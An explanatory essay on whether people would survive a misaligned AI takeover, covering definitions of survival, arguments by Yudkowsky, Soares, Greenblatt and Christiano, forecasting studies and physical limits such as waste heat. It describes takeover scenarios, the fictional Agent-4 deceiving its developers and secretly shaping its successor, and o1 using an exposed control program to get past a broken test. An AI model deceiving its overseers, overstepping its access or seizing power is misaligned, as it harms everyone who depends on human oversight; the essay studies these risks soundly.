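# Human survival under a misaligned AI, and whether it is likelier than survival under an aligned one

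## What counts as surviving a misaligned AI

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of work. AI safety researchers worry that a powerful AI might take control of the world while pursuing goals its makers never intended. Many who write about this possibility assume that humanity would then die out. Fewer ask whether some people would survive, in what condition, and how their chances of survival would compare with those under an AI that works as its makers intended.

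Writers on the subject often misunderstand each other because "survive" can mean anything from living comfortably without political power to existing as a stored brain scan.

### Misalignment, takeover and disempowerment

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ seriously from what its developers, or humanity, intended. An aligned AI reliably acts on the intentions or interests of the people it exists to serve. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast, describes a misaligned system called Agent-4. Its developer, OpenBrain, trains it to follow a written specification of good behaviour, but it ends up with strong drives to grow and to keep producing impressive research. It breaks the specification's honesty rules every day and secretly designs its successor to be loyal to Agent-4. An aligned system in the same job would do the same research, warn its supervisors if it noticed something wrong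 with its own goals, and build the successor they asked for.

Some writers use "aligned" more loosely. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI: scientific barriers keep AI weak, humanity bans the research, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, or the AI's own goals keep it from destroying humanity, which the paper calls "Alignment". In this sense, an AI that seized the planet and kept people in a reserve out of mild sentiment would count as aligned, and survival under a misaligned AI would be nearly impossible by definition. Under the stricter meaning, such an AI is clearly misaligned, and whether people would survive under a misaligned AI remains an open question.

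Takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts a case as takeover only if the AIs are going egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. A general who seizes a country with obedient robots has therefore carried out a coup, not an AI takeover. Greenblatt also excludes cases where the AIs gained their power through a deal with people and largely kept their side of it, and cases where digital minds copied from humans hold an appreciable share of power.

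A misaligned AI that never takes over may leave everyone alive. Its developers might catch it and switch it off, the detect-and-disable route that Cappelen and colleagues describe. Survival is in serious doubt only once the AI holds power that people cannot take back. So if takeovers are at all dangerous, the chance of surviving a misaligned AI must be higher than the chance of surviving a takeover.

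Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human control over the future, with or without extinction. It does not require a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) describes AIs automating one job after another until they hold economic influence and make the decisions, and humanity lives at their whim. It argues that nearly all individuals already have about that little say over the world, so the change might make little practical difference to most of them.

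The meaning of "permanent disempowerment" also varies. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* gives human extinction as its example. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses the term for a future in which humanity survives, possibly in great comfort, with a small fraction of the resources it might have had. In the discussion of that essay, a defence of its position gives rough odds of 20% for extinction and 2% for a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, with most of the remainder going to permanent disempowerment. On those guesses, humanity has about an 80% chance of surviving but only a 2% chance of getting a large share of the resources it might have had.

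### Industrial expansion and the cosmic endowment

People could die after a takeover even if the AI isn't hostile to them. Industrial expansion, meaning very fast growth of AI-run factories, power plants and computers, could make Earth unlivable as a side effect. The human economy doubles roughly every twenty years, but AI 2027 supposes that a self-sufficient robot economy would at first double in about a year. A modern car factory already produces about its own weight in cars in less time than that. If the yearly doubling lasted a decade, the economy would become about a thousand times larger, compared with about 40% larger at the human rate. The scenario also considers an engineered alga that doubles twice a day, which could cover the whole ocean surface in two months.

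Growth on that scale leaves little room for anything else. Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans, dismantling the biosphere for energy and material, and disassembling the planet. In AI 2027, the AI works around people for about three months while it spreads factories and solar panels over prairies and icecaps, then decides they are too much of an impediment and kills them.

The reason for all this building is mostly the resources in space. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts it at about 4 billion galaxies, citing a 2013 calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, at a rate of one every few years according to an estimate in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. An AI that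 held back for a few years to spare the Earth would thus lose about one galaxy in four billion, or something like a hundred billion stars. Whether an AI would regard that loss as small or enormous is one of the main disputes about human survival.

### Who might remain

A surviving pocket is a group of humans that stays alive after an AI takeover but is small relative to today's population or holds few resources. Some discussions of AI safety call these outcomes "semi-success stories" because, although the result is poor, some people survive, and perhaps a significant part of what they value does too. What the AI has to do for such a group to survive varies a good deal from case to case.

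People may survive without the AI doing anything to keep them alive. Overlooked survivors are people it fails to find or does not bother to kill, such as a submarine crew or a family in a bunker. In AI 2027, drones hunt down survivors like these.

A reserve is different because the AI keeps it on purpose. It could be the whole Earth, or a sealed shelter on a planet whose oceans have boiled away. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), an open letter meant to persuade an unfriendly AI that exterminating humanity is against its interest, compares how much mass these options require. The International Space Station weighs about 300 tonnes and supports six people. Turchin assumes an AI could build more efficiently and use ten tonnes per person, or around 100 billion tonnes for all of humanity. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much. If the AI kept only a small group, one base of several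 thousand tonnes would be enough.

Turchin quotes an internet user who compared the forms life in a reserve could take to the ways humans treat animals. People might live like wildlife, mostly left alone but culled when they cause trouble. They might live like livestock, sheltered in exchange for some product, probably information. Or the AI might keep them for a particular skill, as humans keep dogs for their sense of smell, or for entertainment. People would survive in all four cases, though only the wildlife model seems to offer much freedom.

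The world might also be divided among AIs that rule separate territories according to different values. Some of those AIs could be close to aligned, and the people under them could live well beside a region with no people. This is the most likely outcome if many AIs develop slowly side by side. It doesn't fit neatly with the idea of takeover, though, because people whose AI truly serves them still hold some power through it.

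Another possible form of survival is an upload, a person's mind copied from the brain and run on a computer. An upload needs no air, food or planet, so it takes fewer resources to maintain than any reserve for living bodies.

The option that requires the fewest resources is for the AI to kill everyone and keep the data. Turchin asks any AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing or scanning brains, and estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information. The robots in AI 2027 do something like this, scanning their victims' brains and storing the copies "for future study or revival". A scheme in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* requires even less. The AI skips the scans and later restarts humanity, at a convenient date, from genetic records and internet archives, starting with a society of AIs pretending to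 be human. By the proposal's own account, this kills everyone now living and saves only humanity's future.

### What counts as death

The fewer resources a way of preserving humans takes, the more people would deny that anyone had survived. An AI that cares only slightly about keeping humans around has some reason to choose an option that takes few resources, so whether a given future contains any survivors can depend on how death is defined.

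Greenblatt defines death broadly. The definition covers ordinary death and any modification without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as dying, or that turns them into an extremely different person. Under this definition, an AI that rewired every brain to approve of it would have killed everyone. Forced uploading also counts as death unless the person would accept it on reflection, but uploading with consent does not.

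Consent is hard to judge when an AI shapes the options. One reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that steers people into a choice between dying, living in a basic shelter, and being an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. The reader thought most would choose the upload, but that most people with today's beliefs would still call the result closer to death than to survival. Greenblatt replied that counting every upload without informed consent as a death would barely change the overall estimates, because keeping bodies alive takes an AI so few extra resources. That reply depends on the resource estimate being right. Another reader suspected that many religious people would prefer death to life as a copy in an alien zoo.

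Greenblatt agrees that an upload on permanent pause is dead, so the copies in the memory bank in AI 2027 would not count as survivors unless somebody eventually ran them. Some people may not accept even a running copy as survival. A participant in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* saw a being with the same memories as something like a twin who had split off late, and saw no strong reason to want one made.

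AI 2027 describes a stranger case, in which the AI breeds human-like creatures after the last humans die. They are related to people roughly as corgis are to wolves, and they sit in offices looking at readouts and approving of everything. Greenblatt excludes human-like beings whom an AI creates later and who do not really continue anyone now living, so by that standard these creatures are not survivors.

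Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human dies in this broad sense, within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. People who make an informed choice to end their own line do not count. A takeover can therefore be extremely deadly without causing extinction, which is how Greenblatt can expect about half of living people to die after a takeover while putting the chance of extinction at only 25%. If an AI ran a human reserve for four centuries and then closed it, that would not be extinction under Greenblatt's definition, but it would be for Cappelen and colleagues, who look ahead a few thousand years.

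Other writers define survival differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats literal extinction and the collapse of civilisation as separate endpoints. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, so an event could still qualify if a few thousand people survived in a shelter. Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its numbers stay drastically reduced for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count the loss of political control alone as a failure to survive, provided people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. These definitions lead to different conclusions about the same three futures.

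| State of the world after a takeover | Greenblatt | Critch and Tsimerman | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs killed nearly everyone; a few thousand people live on for millennia | No extinction | Omnicide | Humanity did not survive |
| Billions live on, free in private life, under AI rule | No extinction | No omnicide | Humanity survived |
| Billions live on, unable to make meaningful choices | No extinction | No omnicide | Humanity did not survive |

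The top row describes a typical pocket of survivors. Two people can agree on every fact about that world and still give opposite answers if one is asking whether "anyone" would be left and the other whether "humanity" would survive.

### Two questions about survival

Suppose a ferry sinks within sight of land. Nearly all the passengers with life jackets reach the beach, and many of those without them drown. That is all a passenger needs to know to decide whether to put on a jacket. But working out whether most of the survivors had jackets also requires knowing how many passengers had them. If hardly anyone did, most of the survivors may have swum ashore without one, even though jackets made survival more likely.

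How likely people are to survive under an aligned AI or a misaligned one is a separate question from which kind of AI is in charge in most of the possible futures that still contain people. Commenters argued over the second question in 2021 under a forum post called *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*. Its answer also depends on how often developers succeed in aligning AI. If they rarely succeed, most futures with survivors could have a misaligned AI in charge, even if an aligned one would be far safer to live under.

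The comparison counts possible futures regardless of how many people each contains, so a reserve of a thousand people counts as much as a flourishing planet of ten billion. It excludes futures in which nobody ever builds a very powerful AI, although those contain survivors too. The definition of survival affects the misaligned count much more than the aligned one, because stored brain scans, involuntary uploads and small reserves are mostly things a misaligned AI would leave behind. A generous definition therefore counts many misaligned futures as survival, while a strict one, such as that of Cappelen and colleagues, excludes most of those.

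## The case that a misaligned AI leaves no one alive

The best-known argument that nobody would survive comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. They suppose that the AI has some goal unrelated to people, that more energy and matter would help it reach that goal, and that it doesn't care whether anyone lives. It would then kill everyone while pursuing that goal, without hating them, as engineers who flood a valley for a reservoir drown the field mice.

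Soares set out the steps in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The essay explains what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to humans. Whether a real AI would be indifferent needs a further argument, as Soares said several times in the comments. He also added a note at the top to clarify the essay's scope, because some readers took it for a complete case that AI will kill everyone.

### What an indifferent AI gains

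An AI could burn living things for energy and use it to think faster or launch space probes earlier, and so reach more galaxies. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

On Soares's figure, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in ten days. The Sun emits that much in about 0.4 milliseconds, since nearly all its light misses Earth. Although the Sun is a far larger source, Soares argues that the AI could use both the Sun and the forests, and that an indifferent AI would consider only whether the forests hold more energy than it takes to collect. The forests are also close at hand early on, when the AI has few power plants and cannot yet capture much sunlight.

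Capturing the Sun's light would be enough to kill everyone. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures nearly all its light. Soares argues that if an AI built one, the biosphere would freeze, even if the AI never touched a plant or a person. Yudkowsky is more careful about the physics in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, where he writes of sunlight "not transformed to infrared". Collectors shed the energy they use as infrared waste heat, so a planet outside the shell might stay fairly warm. But crops can't grow on that infrared, so people would starve instead of freezing.

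Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who wrote a long reply to Soares, thinks a likelier and more important danger is that the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate. One reader had objected that taking people apart for their atoms assumes a kind of nanotechnology that physics may not allow. Christiano's version makes the argument stronger because factories could overheat the planet without such technology.

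Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would not keep people just because they served its goal, since something else would almost always serve it more efficiently. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical, and people make many car wheels, but the atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and a purpose-built factory would make symmetrical objects faster than a civilisation does. Even if humans ranked near the top by the AI's odd idea of symmetry, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources, much as egg producers bred hens that lay faster and then packed them into cages.

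They apply the same reasoning to the hope of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would want people around. The example applies to any goal for which people are merely a means but, as the two authors point out, not to a goal that is about people's welfare.

### Rivals and guards

Another of Soares's reasons is that people who have built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could build another. Even if they were helpless against the AI already in power, the new one might be able to fight it. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI in power to kill people than to protect every piece of its infrastructure against whatever they built next. He thinks killing them would also be easier than monitoring them, since clever people would try to get round the monitors.

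Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply, answered in the discussion of Soares's essay that guarding humans would take few resources. The AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and they would use little energy compared with human bodies. The guards would be copies of machines the AI already ran everywhere else, and they could also maintain the habitat and look after the people in it.

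By Yudkowsky's own figures, Shulman is right about the resources needed to keep people alive, at least for an AI that commands the whole Sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, leaving aside the energy lost in growing food. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. If the AI set aside one trillionth of the Sun's output for people, each person's share would be about 48,000 watts, nearly 500 times what the body needs. An AI server of the mid-2020s with eight top-end chips draws somewhat more than 10,000 watts, so each share could power several AI guards even on old hardware.

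An AI that has only just taken over controls far fewer resources than it would later. Christiano grants that a weak AI might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict. Once the AI is very powerful, he considers the danger from humanity negligible, because using less than a trillionth of its resources would cut the chance of serious trouble to well under one in a billion. Greenblatt also thinks that an AI without complete dominance might hold on to power more securely by exterminating most people. Leaving aside cases where industrial growth wipes everyone out, Greenblatt guesses that the struggle to take and keep power would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. So if Soares's worry about rivals leads to mass killing, it probably does so early, before the AI's power is secure.

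A wholly indifferent AI would not spare people just because guarding them took few resources. It would place no value on a living person, so it would choose between guarding people and killing them by which took fewer resources. An AI would choose guarding only if it had some reason to want people alive. Shulman suggested a few, including what people might offer in trade or to science and the AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

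### The sunlight calculation

Yudkowsky wrote the sunlight essay in 2024 to rebut a claim common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The claim is that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone. Yudkowsky replies by calculating what a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth alone.

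Sunlight spreads evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches Earth, it has spread over an imaginary sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, d, about 149.6 billion metres. Earth blocks a disc of that light with a radius, R, of 6.37 million metres. The share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² = (6.37 million ÷ 299 billion)² ≈ 0.00000000045

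An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere, so that ordinary daylight still reached Earth, would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy income. Yudkowsky calculates that the same share of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, then about $170 billion, is $77.18. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to anyone who asks.

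The comparison proves only that an agent with no motive to give something up won't do so, even if the amount is small. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", so what Arnault wants matters far more than the size of his fortune. Likewise, if an AI did want people alive, the rest of the solar system would hardly matter, because the 800 billion watts that human bodies need is only about five millionths of the sunlight already falling on Earth.

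Readers objected that Arnault was a poor example. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in question, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Yudkowsky's answer, in the essay, is that even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before making three billion gifts. There are far more than three billion things he could spend it on, so any particular one would be unlikely to receive a share.

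Several readers disputed that answer's treatment of humanity as one applicant among billions. They argued that people already live on the planet whose fate the AI is deciding, so it must make some choice about them, and that people only want to keep what they have. Another reader rebutted this in the voice of GPT-100, a distant successor to today's models. GPT-100 argues that humans are just one of its many predecessors, and that if it saved an Earth for them, every earlier generation of AI would want one too. It adds that people set aside rather little of the planet for chimpanzees.

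I find the readers' point about existing people persuasive as a criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't refute the argument about indifference. An AI can have to decide what to do about humanity and still decide based only on energy. The critics are really arguing that a motive to spare people is more likely than a random $77 gift.

### Why a capable AI would not stop at a modest share

The argument also needs an AI that takes all the sunlight rather than stopping at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect one is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other firm would carry on. The book's supplement adds, in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, that when models have acted a bit lazy, companies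 have already retrained them to push harder.

Yudkowsky's deeper reason is that training a model on hard problems rewards whatever habits solve them, such as checking for errors, backing up and trying another route. He argues that these habits also make a system "go hard", meaning that it keeps looking for ways to win when an easygoing one would quit. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security exercise, o1 had to break into a computer and read a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the computer from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the target computer with an instruction to print the text.

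The episode is good evidence of persistence, but a persistent system doesn't necessarily seek unlimited resources. Once the model got its text, it had no further use for the network. The same limitation applies to Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish. It contests every pawn, and a version that kindly gave pawns away would be harder to build, but it doesn't seize more computers once it has won. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2* raises a similar objection by asking whether an AI that people leave alone does anything at all.

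To explain why a persistent AI would also want more resources, Yudkowsky supposes that training leaves it with a messy collection of perhaps a hundred goals. If ninety-nine are easy to satisfy but one always benefits from a little more energy, the AI as a whole will want more energy. He expects at least one goal like that because a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with built-in limits on space, time and effort.

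The reasoning about the hundred goals holds only if none of the other ninety-nine conflict with expansion. One of them might be a dislike of change, which Greenblatt mentions as a possible reason for an AI not to expand quickly. Another might be some liking for people. A messier collection of goals is more likely to include an open-ended one, but also more likely to include a motive for sparing someone.

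Even an AI with modest wants might not stay modest. A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that meets a fixed standard, without looking for the best one. *Can we just make it lazy?*, also from the book's supplement, compares it to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a hard-working servant. Building a more driven AI may meet the satisficer's standard, so it has no reason to reject that plan, and it might just as easily remove its own laziness.

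This shows only that a satisficer's goal permits an immodest successor, not that the satisficer would build one. *Unoptimised vs antioptimised* notes that an ordinary satisficer's goal doesn't penalise transforming the universe, but that the satisficer is also content with a lazy solution if it finds one. Building a stronger mind may not be the lazy solution, since the satisficer would have to solve the alignment problem itself to make sure that its successor shared its goals, and it could lose everything if it failed.

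An AI would be safer if it preferred doing its job and stopping to transforming the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could reliably instil this preference. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that developers would get a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI grew more capable and began to modify itself. They argue that an instruction to push the world in some direction is simpler than one to push it a little, never too much, and never to build anything that pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from past research on the problem, but it remains a prediction about systems nobody has built.

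Some researchers think AIs could have wants that take little to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from its grader, which developers could give it. The essay still expects such AIs to be at high risk of taking control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity. It also warns that an AI whose wants are already met might try less hard, a trade-off Yudkowsky expects companies to refuse.

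Competition supports the claim about resources better than psychology does. Greenblatt argues that if several AIs share power and only some want rapid growth, the growth happens anyway unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to prevent it. So the argument requires only one capable AI to be insatiable, provided nobody stops it.

### Whether the AI would be indifferent

Greenblatt accepts the central claim that if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But Greenblatt disputes that the AIs would have no reason to spare people. Sparing them would take so few resources that even faint concern might be enough, provided the AI was willing to give up those resources.

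Christiano agrees that an AI might kill people out of pure indifference but thinks three other causes are more likely. The most likely is war between AIs, because growing a few days faster could decide which of them ends up with most of the resources. A weak AI might also kill people during the takeover, for instance by carrying out threats. Or an AI might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. An AI that cared somewhat about people could still kill them in any of these ways. Christiano therefore puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at around 50%.

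Soares replied that he didn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but expected it to build an improved imitation and discard the originals, which he counts as death. He also said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

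The book makes a stronger claim. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* calls everyone's death "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival, but adds that the book's title does not express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison. Soares stood by the warning in 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy interviewed him about why public discussion of extinction had faded.

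Reviewers have mostly challenged other parts of the case. Lawfare's review says the book's thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares were right on all three, they would still have to show that a victorious AI would have no effective motive to keep anyone alive.

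*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI probably wouldn't pick up stray concerns from its surroundings as people do, and that any it did pick up would probably change as the AI reflected on itself and as its other wishes interfered. The argument therefore no longer requires the AI to be totally indifferent to people. An AI might be curious about people, or want to conserve some version of them, and still not want those now alive to go on with their lives.

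## Survivors whom the AI overlooks or does not bother to kill

An AI with no interest in keeping people alive might still fail to kill all of them. People live almost everywhere on Earth, including places where an AI would have little reason to look. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave the examples of about two million people in the Sahara and roughly ten thousand in isolated tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. One team thought the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument against extinction by AI.

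### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range political and economic questions. The rest were experts, including about 30 AI experts. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

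According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, a catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI killed everyone or cut the population below 5,000, so an outcome with 4,000 survivors would have counted as extinction. The table gives each group's median forecast and the ratio between the two.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
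|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts, AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, AI extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Ratio | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |

By 2100, extinction makes up about 18% of the superforecasters' catastrophe risk and 25% of the experts'. These figures are rough, because the middle forecaster on one question may not be the middle forecaster on the other. They also include catastrophes in which no AI seizes power, such as a faulty military AI starting a war that kills a tenth of humanity, so the share of takeovers that end in extinction should be higher.

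The superforecasters' ratio falls steeply over time, which suggests they expected later AIs to be better at killing the last few people. Some participants argued that an advanced AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of. Others doubted it would bother to kill everyone. One team thought even an AI devoted to making paperclips would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for raw material. Another remarked that an AI fighting its human rivals would have no more reason to exterminate remote villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate the world's raccoons.

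Raccoons are a convenient example, since they do well around people. In a 2023 follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 participants who worried more about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, rather than to raccoons. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median worried participant gave 32%. For an existential catastrophe, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. That category covered both extinction and a population stuck below one million for a million years, so it included most cases in which only small groups survive.

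The two groups' estimates differed 32-fold for mass death and about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. Doubts about whether an AI could kill the last survivors therefore explain only part of the disagreement, as Rosenberg and colleagues concluded. Those doubts still mattered to the sceptics. The question they found second most informative was whether, by 2030, leading superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100.

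The 2022 forecasts underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But accuracy on such short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-range risk, so the experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that their extinction forecast was better.

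Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey, members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Readers discussed this result under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One of the institute's staff expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it. If the effect lowered the extinction forecasts more than the catastrophe forecasts, the true ratios between them would be quite different. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to anticipate unprecedented events.

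In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about AI catastrophe, using the same threshold. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute published no extinction forecast alongside these figures, so the 2022 ratios are still the most recent.

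### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction without working out how an AI would kill everyone. A team at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to work this out in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described the work in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

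Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, not the collapse of society.

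They concluded that even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. Disease was a more plausible way to cause extinction, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle for the AI would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. Ordinary global warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but deliberate use of much stronger greenhouse gases might not.

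Vermeer's team concluded that it would be very hard, though possible, for an AI to cause human extinction. They thought the AI would have to do all four of these things: adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had collapsed.

That list is reasonable for an AI that sets out to exterminate humanity using today's known threats. It fits a completed takeover less well. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but the team did not study a planet-wide expansion of AI-run industry, which could kill people without anyone intending it. An AI already in control would also have no need to hide or recruit helpers.

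The AI would also have plenty of time, as the report's critics have stressed. An isolated village can outlast a pandemic, but not an AI that will still be running the world in a thousand years and can try again with better tools if its first attempt leaves survivors.

### How deadly the takeover would be

How many people die in the takeover itself depends heavily on how strong the AI is when it acts. A weak AI has more to gain from killing people, because they could still launch missiles, sabotage its computers or build a rival. But if it still needs people to run power stations and chip factories, killing them would remove workers it depends on. The incentive to kill should therefore be greatest for an AI that has enough robots to manage without people but isn't yet strong enough to ignore them.

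An AI might pass through that stage quickly or avoid a fight during it. Greenblatt points to the AI 2027 scenario, in which the AI builds up power gradually with human cooperation. By the time it kills people, their deaths make almost no difference to its control of the world. Killing many people earlier would have made the outcome less certain and provoked a stronger response. An AI might also want to keep human allies during the transition.

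Greenblatt supports this with a comparison to coups. People who seize a country usually kill a small share of its population, and Greenblatt thinks that avoiding bloodshed is often their best strategy. Readers objected that coup leaders hold back because they want subjects who pay taxes and staff ministries, whereas an AI with robots wouldn't need them. Greenblatt answered that rulers need very few of their citizens in countries where most of the wealth comes from minerals, but conceded that there is a more basic difference, because indiscriminate killing does little to help a human coup and might help an AI takeover.

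The objection seems right about what happens after a takeover. Before then, the comparison still partly holds. Coup plotters avoid massacres partly because a massacre turns undecided people into opponents, and an AI that depended on human cooperation would have the same reason for restraint. It would lose that reason as its robots took over the work people did for it.

Competition among rogue AIs would make a bloodless takeover less likely. If there are many in different situations, at least one is more likely to gain from mass killing. Each would also have reason to strike before its rivals, perhaps with a risky plan it would otherwise reject. Failed attempts could kill many people, even if the AI that eventually won killed hardly anyone.

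None of this gives an AI much reason to hunt down the last survivors during the struggle for power. Greenblatt asks how much an AI's chances improve if it kills 90% of people instead of 30%. Going from 99% to 100% would presumably help even less, because the people most able to resist live near armies, governments and data centres, while remote survivors such as herders in the Sahara have no missiles. That fits Greenblatt's view that the struggle could kill a great many people but would rarely cause extinction.

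### How long an overlooked group could last

AISafety.info, a website run by specialists and volunteers, replies to the forecasters in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that people who survive the takeover would still have to live on the same planet as the AI. A nuclear explosion has a limited blast radius, and antibodies limit a pandemic, but an AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system, long after Earth had become unlivable.

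Heat alone could set a deadline. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry on Earth starts at the human level and doubles every year, as the robot economy in AI 2027 does at first, and draws its power from nuclear reactors or from collectors in space. Its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight after about twelve and a half years:

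20 trillion × 2^12.55 ≈ 120,000 trillion watts

Earth would then have to shed twice as much heat as it does now. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet's average temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), from about 288 kelvin to about 342 kelvin, or nearly 70°C. The real figure would probably be higher, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Solar panels on the ground would add far less heat, because they mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would compete with plants for the light.

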